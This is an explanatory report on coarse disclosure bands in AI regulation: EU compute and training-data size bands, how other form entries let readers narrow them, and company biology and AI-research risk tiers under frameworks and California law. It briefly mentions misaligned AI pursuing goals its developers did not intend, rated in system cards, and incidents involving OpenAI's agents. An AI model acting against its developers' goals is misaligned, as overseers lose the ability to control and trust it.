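Near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, errors in the estimate matter more than rounding. The Commission lets developers estimate compute by any method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true value could therefore be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁵. For any reported figure between about 0.77 and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

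The same margin of 30% either way applies to the AI Office's more precise figure, so "2.4 × 10²⁵" means 1.7 to 3.1 × 10²⁵. That range is wider than the one left by rounding to one significant figure. The second digit is still useful for checking the developer's calculation, but it adds little information about the size of the run.

The Commission has been more specific about what counts as training compute. For a model that doesn't pose systemic risk, developers count only the operations that directly update its parameters. To decide whether a model crosses the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, they must use a broader, cumulative count. This count includes the compute spent on generating non-public synthetic data, even if the developer discards most of it. It excludes safety testing, failed experiments and the training of any "parent" model whose outputs were used to train the new one.

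Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on updating parameters and 3 × 10²⁴ on generating synthetic data. The cumulative total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. If the developer wrongly counted only the parameter updates, it would report the order of magnitude as 10²⁴, and the national authority would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

The AI Office learns that a model has crossed the compute threshold through a notification separate from the form. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP or will do so. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the notification can come before training starts. It must give the compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it.

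The developer can argue in its notification that the model isn't among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk. The Commission then considers, among other things, how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A tenfold band is too wide for this decision, because runs of 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ would fall in the same band, but the developer with the larger run would have a much harder case to make.

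### How other entries undo the bands

National authorities get a band for parameters and an order of magnitude for compute. They also get two precise entries that depend on those quantities, so they can calculate narrower ranges, as economists did with US employment data. The calculations here are illustrations and don't come from the code.

One of the precise entries is inference compute, the number of operations a finished model needs to do a task. The form includes it because the Act requires developers to document a model's energy consumption. According to a footnote, energy use after training depends on more than the model itself, so developers report compute instead. They choose a sample task, describe it, and give the number of operations to two significant figures.

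The form's examples are 5.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for the amount of computation and "generating 100000 tokens" for the task. If both described the same model, that model would need 5.1 × 10¹² operations per token. A model needs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses to produce a token, so this one would have about 2.6 × 10¹² active parameters.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the number of active parameters is a minimum for the total. This model's parameter entry would be the open-ended band "more than 1 trillion", but the reader now knows that the total is at least 2.6 trillion.

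If every parameter of the 400-billion-parameter model is active, generating 100,000 tokens takes 8.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A reader who sees that figure can work back to 400 billion parameters, give or take 1%, so the band of 100 to 500 billion no longer conceals the model's size.

The reader can then estimate training compute with the earlier formula of six operations per parameter per token. The national authority has the amount of training data to one significant figure, so "1 × 10¹³" tokens could be anywhere from 9.5 to 15 trillion. The estimate is therefore between 2.3 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

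Energy use gives a separate estimate of training compute. Suppose the developer reports 2.0 × 10⁴ megawatt-hours for training, which is 7.2 × 10¹³ joules. At 2 to 4 × 10¹¹ operations per joule, that would be enough for 1.4 to 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The efficiency range is an assumption based on H100 chips. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If each chip draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, it performs 3.5 to 4.1 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. At 30% of peak speed and the same power, it performs 2.1 to 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule.

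| What the national authority uses | Possible training compute (10²⁵ FLOP) | Uncertainty removed from the tenfold band |
|---|---|---|
| Order of magnitude, rounded down | 1 to 10 | None |
| Also the parameter band and data size | 1 to 4.5 | 35% |
| Order of magnitude and energy | 1.4 to 2.9 | 70% |
| Order of magnitude, data size and inference compute | 2.3 to 3.6 | 80% |
| All of these | 2.3 to 2.9 | 90% |

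When the national authority combines all the entries, its range is narrower than the range allowed by the 30% error margin around the AI Office's own figure, though the entries may also contain errors.

The calculation's weakest assumption is probably that the model saw each token only once. Developers often repeat data. One of the Commission's example models trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, about 10 trillion in all. Anyone who used the size of that dataset in the formula would underestimate the compute by a factor of 164. The formula also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data, which counts towards the threshold.

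The inference calculation depends on the sample task. If the model reads a long prompt, or produces hidden reasoning that the developer leaves out of the token count, dividing by the number of tokens overestimates the number of parameters. Long inputs also need operations that don't depend on the parameter count.

Energy is a good guide to training compute only if the reader knows the hardware. Newer chips and less precise arithmetic both allow more operations per joule, and the Commission counts operations the same way at any precision. If the efficiency could be anywhere from 2 to 10 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule, the same energy figure would be consistent with 1.4 to 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and remove only 30% of the uncertainty. The developer may write "N/A" if its cloud or hardware supplier hasn't provided the information it needs.

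National authorities can also see descriptions of how the developer measured each quantity. The form allows a developer that doesn't know its energy use to estimate it from the compute used. If the description includes the conversion factor, an authority can reverse the calculation and recover the compute figure almost exactly.

None of this helps a rival that has only the downstream provider's version, because that version contains no figures for data size, energy or inference compute. The form therefore protects exact numbers best from the readers most likely to misuse them, and poorly from national officials, who must by law keep them secret anyway. But if the rougher figures are meant to limit how many offices hold the precise ones, they mostly fail.

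Reporting energy as an order of magnitude could keep it from narrowing the compute band, but wouldn't always. For the 2.4 × 10²⁵ run, "10⁴ megawatt-hours" would mean 10,000 to 100,000, enough for 0.7 to 14 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the compute band would stay as wide as before. But if a run used 9,000 megawatt-hours, the energy entry would be "10³", which would limit compute to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reader who also saw a compute entry of "10²⁵" would then know the true figure to within a factor of 1.4.

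A better solution would be for the AI Office to answer the national authority's question itself. It already handles every request, so it could look at the exact figures and pass on only the conclusion, for instance that the model is above 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Who has signed, and what the EU has enforced

The form's bands apply only to developers that have signed the transparency chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) reported a higher number for Euronews, about 26 initial signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must meet the Act's transparency rules another way. Meta refused to sign, claiming the code restricts innovation. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list either.

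Developers that haven't signed the code must still meet the Act's documentation duties. The Commission expects them to explain how they comply, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's, and warns that they may get more requests for information. A developer that doesn't sign because it wants to protect its secrets could therefore end up giving officials more detail than if it had signed.

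The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and may use its formal powers if these aren't sufficient, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

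The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from these requests that the AI Office expects developers to have drafted their documentation already. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and saw the process from their side.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission's questions covered how developers prevent model theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The reported questions had little to do with model size.

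In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Officials worried about a particular model's behaviour are unlikely to ask about its parameter count first.

The AI Omnibus, a law adopted in July 2026, also reduced the role of national authorities. The Commission now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). In October it published draft rules for such cases that would let the companies see the evidence against them only through outside advisers. US trade lawyers handle a rival's figures in much the same way.

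National authorities will mostly need the form for high-risk systems that one company builds on another's model. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for most of those systems to December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office therefore has about a year to add a rounding rule and deal with the energy and inference entries before national authorities have much reason to ask for them.

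## Size bands in the EU public summary of training data

The documentation form is confidential, so the public learns about a model's training data from a separate summary. Developers report the amount of data in this summary as one of three very wide bands, while the AI Office can see it to two significant figures on the form. The bands hide developers' totals well but don't help readers tell the leading models apart.

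The EU requires the summary mainly to help rights holders, such as authors and photographers, find out whether a developer used their work. They need the names of websites and datasets more than the total size of the data, and most developers have been vague about those names.

### What developers must publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source developers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content using the AI Office's template. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights under EU law. It should also be useful to people whose personal data ended up in a model, companies that build products on it, and researchers.

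The template asks where the data came from, how the developer respected copyright holders' opt-outs and how it removed illegal content. The developer also ticks a size band for each type of data:

| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Top band | Middle band, top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion | 10,000 |
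| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours | 100 |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours | 100 |

The developer estimates the size of the training data after filtering and before training, adds all sources together, and may leave out datasets that keep changing. Repeated passes over the same data presumably don't count. If so, the developer of the model that trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times would report only 61 billion.

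Few new language models could fall in the lowest text band, because a model trained on a single pass through a billion tokens would need about 17 trillion parameters to reach the Commission's 10²³ FLOP line for general-purpose models. The developer of an image generator trained on little text might use the band, as might a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, since it reports only the data it added. Most developers of new language models choose between the bands below and above 10 trillion tokens.

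### From a token count to three bands

On 17 January 2025 the European AI Office (2025) presented a draft approach to companies, rights holders and campaigners. The draft was more precise than the final template, which the Commission published that July.

| Entry | January 2025 proposal | Final template |
|---|---|---|
| Total text | Number of tokens or bytes | One of three bands |
| Total audio and video | Number of minutes | One of three bands for each |
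| Amount from each kind of source | Required | Not required |
| Public datasets to name | Those above 5% of the data in that category | Those above 3% of the public data of that type |
| Crawled websites to name | Top 10% of domains for each type of data | Top 10% of domains, "in a representative manner across all modalities" |

The final template is stricter in one respect, because the lower percentage makes developers name smaller public datasets. Otherwise it asks for less.

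The Commission used size bands to protect trade secrets. According to its notice, the template doesn't require the exact mix of sources, only "three very broad ranges" for each type of data. In January the AI Office had described the principle as "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". A footnote in the July text is meant to cite EU case law supporting the approach, but it names no case.

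The bands are wider than they need to be to protect a developer's training recipe, although an exact total could help a competitor work it out. A competitor that already believes a model used 15 to 60 trillion tokens learns nothing from "more than 10 trillion", and would also learn nothing from a narrower band of "10 to 100 trillion".

The change also looks larger than necessary. In its account of the consultation, the AI Office recorded that industry opposed disclosing the precise composition of the data, individual works and web addresses, and processing methods. It recorded no objection to disclosing a single total, although companies wanted "trade secrets" read broadly. The AI Office could have dropped the amounts for each source and kept the total, perhaps rounded.

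Open Future, a group that campaigns for openness in digital policy, had proposed its own template with exact sizes. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) blames industry lobbying for the "broad, approximate ranges" that replaced them. Many rights holders had asked for a list of every work used, which the Commission rejected as going beyond a "summary".

### What developers have filed

Compliance started slowly. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) and found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They also assessed a Microsoft document that had a similar layout but did not mention the Act. They found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

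Two of them work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which has since kept an archive of the summaries. It held 39 when enforcement began in August. By December 2026 the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, including summaries from all six of those companies and from the Chinese developers ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent. It also listed 46 models that appeared to need a summary but for which the lab could find none, though another model's summary may cover some of them.

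The lab grades each summary against 242 questions about how clearly and completely the developer filled in the template, but it doesn't count the size bands. Kieran Maynard, who runs an independent dataset of the filings, did so for a smaller group. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, counted eleven entries from nine developers in July 2026:

| Text band | Entries | Models |
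|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion tokens | 0 | None |
| 1 billion to 10 trillion | 5 | Three versions of Microsoft's Phi-4, SpeakLeash's Bielik, Bria 3.2 |
| Over 10 trillion | 6 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, xAI's Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark, Swiss AI's Apertus-70B, Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B |
| No size given | 0 | None |

The sample is small, and three of the five entries in the middle band are Microsoft's. Maynard had found six more summaries but hadn't yet checked them. Still, developers seem willing to report data size in bands this wide.

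Only Bria gave more exact figures in that group, "up to 19.2 billion tokens" and "479 million images". The top of its text band is about 520 times its stated token limit.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the Swiss National AI Institute similarly ticked the top text band for a newer model, Apertus 1.5, and wrote "17 trillion tokens" underneath, in a space the template provides for other units of measurement. It ticked the middle bands for images and audio, and named its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so a dataset close to the 10-trillion-token boundary could fall on either side of it.

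Neither example proves that a leading company could publish its total without harming itself. The Swiss institute makes its data public anyway, and Bria advertises that it licenses everything it trains on. Both gain from openness in a way that OpenAI or Google might not.

### How soon the top band filled up

When the Commission introduced the template in July 2025, its top band was probably already too broad to distinguish between the largest language models. Johnston points out in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. That was 50% more than the top band's lower limit.

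OpenAI ticked the top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", for GPT-5.2, which reached the EU market in December 2025, and again for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published that September, it ticked the top band for text, images, audio and video. A reader can't tell from these filings whether the amount of text doubled, stayed the same or fell between models.

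The bands for the other types of data also do little to distinguish these models. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark were all in the top band for all four types. The bands can show that a model was trained on video, which helps separate these systems from text-only ones but not compare them with each other.

The bands are no better as a guide to computing power. SmolLM3 has three billion parameters. If it trained once on 11 trillion tokens, the run took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took over a hundred times as much, yet its developer would tick the middle band because the model trained on exactly 10 trillion tokens.

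Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, expects pressure for finer bands or actual numbers, because the template puts models trained on 12 trillion and 50 trillion tokens in the same band. Tenfold steps like those the European Chemicals Agency added to its top band wouldn't separate these models, since both fall between 10 and 100 trillion. A boundary at 30 trillion would, but it would also reveal more about any model close to it.

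Readers can sometimes narrow the top band because developers must name large public datasets. Suppose a developer trains only on public text, ticks "more than 10 trillion" and lists a 500-billion-token dataset as large. That dataset must make up over 3% of the public text, so the total is less than 16.7 trillion tokens. For a rival that had expected 10 to 100 trillion, this cuts the range by 78% on a logarithmic scale. The limit is only rough if the developer used a different tokenizer, and the method fails if much of the text came from the developer's own crawlers.

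### What a rights holder can learn

A novelist can't tell from the size band, or even from an exact figure, whether a company trained on their book. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, which would be one part in 92 million of a 12-trillion-token dataset, or one part in 385 million of a 50-trillion-token dataset.

Amounts for each source would be more useful, at least for bargaining. A newspaper with an archive of 2 billion tokens could ask for a better price if it knew that a developer had licensed only 100 billion tokens in all, because its archive would add 2%. Developers use the template to report whether they licensed data, not how much, so a company with one small licence ticks the same box as one that licensed nearly everything.

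The most useful entry for many rights holders should be the list of crawled websites. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this list should cover the top 10% of domains, or for smaller companies the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. But the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. A month later, OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra gave categories such as "legal and government resources" and "document-hosting and sharing services", which don't let a publisher check whether its own site was crawled.

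OpenAI's list of large public datasets is also short, containing only Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, as a source of text. OpenAI reported using public datasets of images, audio and video too, but named none of them. Either the list is incomplete, or no public dataset of these types exceeded the 3% limit, in which case OpenAI must have used at least 34 datasets of each type.

A website owner can't tell from the name Common Crawl alone whether their pages were used, because the archive comes in dated versions with different pages. According to the AI Accountability Lab, most developers that use the archive don't say which version. The Swiss institute names and links to its large datasets, so a rights holder can search many of them directly, which is much more helpful than knowing that the datasets total 17 trillion tokens.

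Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, distinguish descriptions of a dataset from "membership access", which lets someone submit a document and learn whether the dataset contains it. Membership access is closer to what the novelist needs but harder to provide, partly because many documents overlap and somebody has to decide what counts as a match. The Commission recommends but does not require a limited version, in which developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

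### Are the bands worth having?

Campaigners doubt that developers have many trade secrets to protect. Before the Commission drew up the template, Open Future (2024) argued that trade secrets shouldn't be a blanket excuse for withholding information about training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that complete summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets because the leading developers all start from much the same public data.

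This is a good argument for naming websites, but a weaker one for publishing exact sizes. Two companies can collect the same web pages and filter them very differently. Since the template counts data after filtering, a rival could use exact totals to estimate roughly how much each company discarded. The Commission has therefore protected a number that matters more to competitors than to most rights holders, which seems reasonable as long as developers fill in the rest of the template.

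Fixed bands also have an advantage over letting companies choose their own words. California's training-data law, AB 2013, allows "general ranges" without defining them. Johnston found that Anthropic answered "billions of tokens", and considers this too low by at least four orders of magnitude. A developer that ticks "more than 10 trillion" doesn't reveal much, but it does make a claim that could be false.

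Outsiders can't easily check that claim. Shen and colleagues note that verifying such descriptions from a finished model alone is extremely difficult. The AI Office can check it more easily because it can ask for the more precise figure.

Maynard reports that a coalition of 38 organisations of creators and rights holders has complained that the EU's rules don't give them enough information to exercise their rights. Narrower size bands would do little to address that complaint. They would help researchers track the growth of training data, and the Commission can revise the template. The AI Office could do more for rights holders by enforcing the template's existing requirement to list domains.

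## Risk tiers in company frameworks and US state laws

The size bands for training data have fixed edges, such as 10 trillion tokens. Once a developer has chosen a tokenizer, it can count whether its dataset exceeds them. For dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, developers use qualitative tiers. Staff look at test results and expert opinions and judge whether the model fits a tier's description.

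California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely on these company frameworks. California's law lets each company define its own tiers, publish summaries of its risk assessments and redact some details.

### Why the edge is a judgement

In August 2026 OpenAI spent several days testing Astra, an unreleased model. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", the highest tier in its framework, but it did not say that Astra had them.

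A developer can put a model in a higher tier because tests revealed a dangerous capability or because they could not rule it out. The second reason is common. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore report different tiers if one chooses the higher tier when tests are inconclusive and the other does so only when tests confirm the capability.

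Anthropic's early rules relied more on numbers, and it later dropped some of them. Its first policy, from 2023, used tests specified in advance and a sixfold safety buffer. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, because predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. It also dropped the sixfold figure because nobody could confidently predict how large the buffer needed to be. By February 2026, ruling out one of its thresholds for AI research required assessments that Anthropic (2026) called "more subjective than we would like".

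### The tiers at three companies

OpenAI has two capability tiers, High and Critical. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If the capability is Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently reduce the risks during development. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High capability in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, for a public release, safeguards against misuse. The same analysis found that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability when it published the framework in April 2025.

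The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For these models, the company maintains its "ASL-3" protections, which include programs that screen conversations, access controls for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and extra security. For CB-2, which concerns new kinds of weapon, the company extends protections at least that strong to more uses of the model and advises policymakers on detecting and responding to the threat.

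Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) covers Google DeepMind's models. It sets "critical" levels for severe harm and, for some risks, lower "tracked" levels for significant harm. A model reaches the critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". At that level, Google recommends security against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It also requires a safety case before release, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google acknowledges that these assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

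For biology, the tiers compare roughly as follows:

| Company | Lower tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: helps people with basic training create known threats | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic training make known weapons | CB-2: lets a well-funded team develop new weapons without a world-leading specialist |
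| Google | Tracked: helps people with low to medium resources, with a material risk of significant harm | Critical: helps the same people, with additional expected harm at severe scale |

### How biology tests became a tier

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document it published with the model on September 22, puts the model at CB-1 but not CB-2. The company placed Claude Mythos 5.2 in the same tier in November. Its recent models had already reached CB-1, so the important decision was whether these two had reached CB-2.

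Anthropic based its decision on Opus 5.5 mainly on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had placed below CB-2 three weeks earlier. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in it.

The Mythos 5.2 card contains more numbers, some of which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes and discusses. Participants used the model for 16 hours on one of two scenarios. One involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people, and the other rare earths. The main results were:

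- Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
- In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished in time without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 said so.
- No report, with this model or earlier ones, had scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Sixteen hours is two eight-hour working days, so the graders' estimate implies that Mythos 5.2 made the work about 7.5 times faster. If the Opus 5.5 participants had the same time limit, their speedup was about 4.2 times. Both figures rest on people's estimates of what they could have done without the model. A comparison with similar people working without it would be stronger evidence.

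The speed-up did not put Mythos 5.2 in CB-2, because that tier depends on whether the model can replace a rare specialist. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computational analysis but had "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model cited papers with only shallow relevance and overestimated the novelty of a small variation on existing work. A model that kept making these mistakes could speed up competent scientists much more and still remain below CB-2.

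### Would these tests catch a sudden jump?

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews system cards in detail, agrees that Mythos 5.2 is not CB-2. But he asks what higher number would have changed that conclusion, and Anthropic's definition doesn't include one. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and doubts that this testing method will catch the change in advance.

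New ways of working with a model could make it more dangerous without any change to the model itself, which is a serious problem for any tier that a company assigns at release. The Mythos 5.2 exercise gives a reason to expect this. Participants had significant operational problems that Anthropic attributed partly to its products and tools, so better tools alone might have produced better reports.

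Judging each model against the previous one adds to the risk, because steps that each look modest can add up to a large change. The graders' estimate rose by 79% between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, released seven weeks apart. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis, identified no automated test for CB-2 newer than May 2026, three months before Mythos 5.1 was released. Repeating old tests makes models easier to compare but could miss a skill that no earlier model had.

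### What the tier hides and the card reveals

"CB-1 but not CB-2" describes both Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, so the label shows none of the increase from 8.4 to 15 days. The label also did not convey an important warning in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card gave Mythos 5 the same tier but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". An official deciding how closely to watch the model would learn much more from those words than from the tier.

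The cards also contain coarsened numbers, such as a feasibility score of "no higher than 3 out of 10". That band is fairly informative, but readers don't know the score at which Anthropic would have declared CB-2. A training-compute band has the opposite problem, because the legal threshold is public and only the developer's value is uncertain.

A rival can also learn from the Mythos 5.2 card that the model is strong at literature review and weak at judging novelty, but can learn little about how Anthropic trained it. These details therefore help a rival much less than an exact compute figure would. A rival could also learn about the model's strengths by using it.

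Readers can't infer how strict the safeguards are from the tier, either. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its Fable models, even though Opus 5.5 was below CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed the safeguards in August so that Fable 5 blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology.

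One-word labels are also easy to get wrong. Anthropic (2026) first summarised the risk of harm from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) as "low" in its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 25 it corrected this to "very low", to match a later section of the card. The September card for Opus 5.5 rated the risk "low", so anyone who had read only the uncorrected summary of the earlier card would have missed the increase. A number can contain a typing error too, but readers can often catch it from the supporting figures.

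### Does "High" mean the same elsewhere?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies capability thresholds as a common element of twelve companies' policies, but the companies set them at different levels. In biology, OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 are the closest match, since both concern people with basic training and known weapons. Google's critical level is probably closer to these than to OpenAI's Critical, despite the shared name, because it concerns people with limited resources and doesn't require a new weapon.

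No Google tier corresponds to CB-2. For CB-2, Anthropic has in mind a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. If a model could help such a team design a new pathogen but was too difficult for anyone less skilled to use, it would cross CB-2. It might not reach either of Google's levels, because those concern low- to medium-resourced groups.

The companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If a 2023 model gave some useful help, that help would count in Google's comparison but not in Anthropic's.

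Google can also consider competitors' models when deciding whether to release its own. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Two Google models in the same tier could therefore get different safeguards, depending on what other companies had already released.

A regulator could ask each company to report its results on one agreed test alongside its tier. The results would show whether two models with different tier labels performed differently on that test, but not which model was more dangerous, because one test covers only part of the risk.

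### When a company redefines a tier

A company can redefine a tier without renaming it. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. By July 2026 its threshold for new weapons required a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic had last revised that threshold in May 2026, shortly before releasing Mythos 5, to "better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic said Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced groups, which comes close to the 2025 wording but falls short of the 2026 threshold.

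The new wording may well describe the danger better, but readers can't treat "threshold not crossed" in 2025 and in 2026 as the same result. Anthropic keeps its old policies online and lists the changes, so readers can find out how the wording changed.

The threshold for automating AI research has moved more often. Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 and revised it in July. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach twice the rate the company would expect without significant AI help and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. The July version makes clear that a large boost from AI doesn't count if overall progress is constant or slowing.

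Suppose AI progress used to run at 10 points a year on some scale and would now have slowed to 5 without help from AI. If AI tools bring it back up to 10, they have doubled the pace of research, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it wants the threshold to detect progress that is likely to keep accelerating.

This helps explain a dispute over whether Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold. Anthropic decided it had not, and Mowshowitz strongly disagrees. He cites an estimate by the nonprofit evaluator METR that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate looks very close to 2, but under the July definition, a figure for how much AI helps isn't enough on its own to show whether the model crossed the threshold.

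Outside tests don't necessarily establish whether a model has reached a threshold either. The Opus 5.5 card described METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's decision on AI research. But METR, which tested the model on five tasks over 10 business days, cautioned that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any specific threshold (METR, 2026).

A company can also change what a tier requires of it. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy turned some of its own commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic still promises at least ASL-3 protections for its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

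### What California asks for

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

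The Act doesn't require a developer to publish its compute figure, but a company that files a report under it in effect places itself in an open-ended top band, "more than 10²⁶". The 2.4 × 10²⁵ run in the earlier example would be well below this threshold.

California law requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law allows the developer to use "multiple-tiered thresholds" and to define them itself. The developer can later redefine its tiers, but if it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

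A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part when it releases a new frontier model. The Act does not specify how precise these summaries must be, whereas international trade law requires enough detail for a "reasonable understanding" of what a company has withheld. California instead bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a vague, true statement could comply with that ban.

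Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A redaction, like the empty brackets in merger decisions, shows readers that a result is missing but not what it was. Coarsening is usually better when a rough number is safe to publish, while redaction suits details such as a method for evading safeguards, where even an approximate description could help an attacker.

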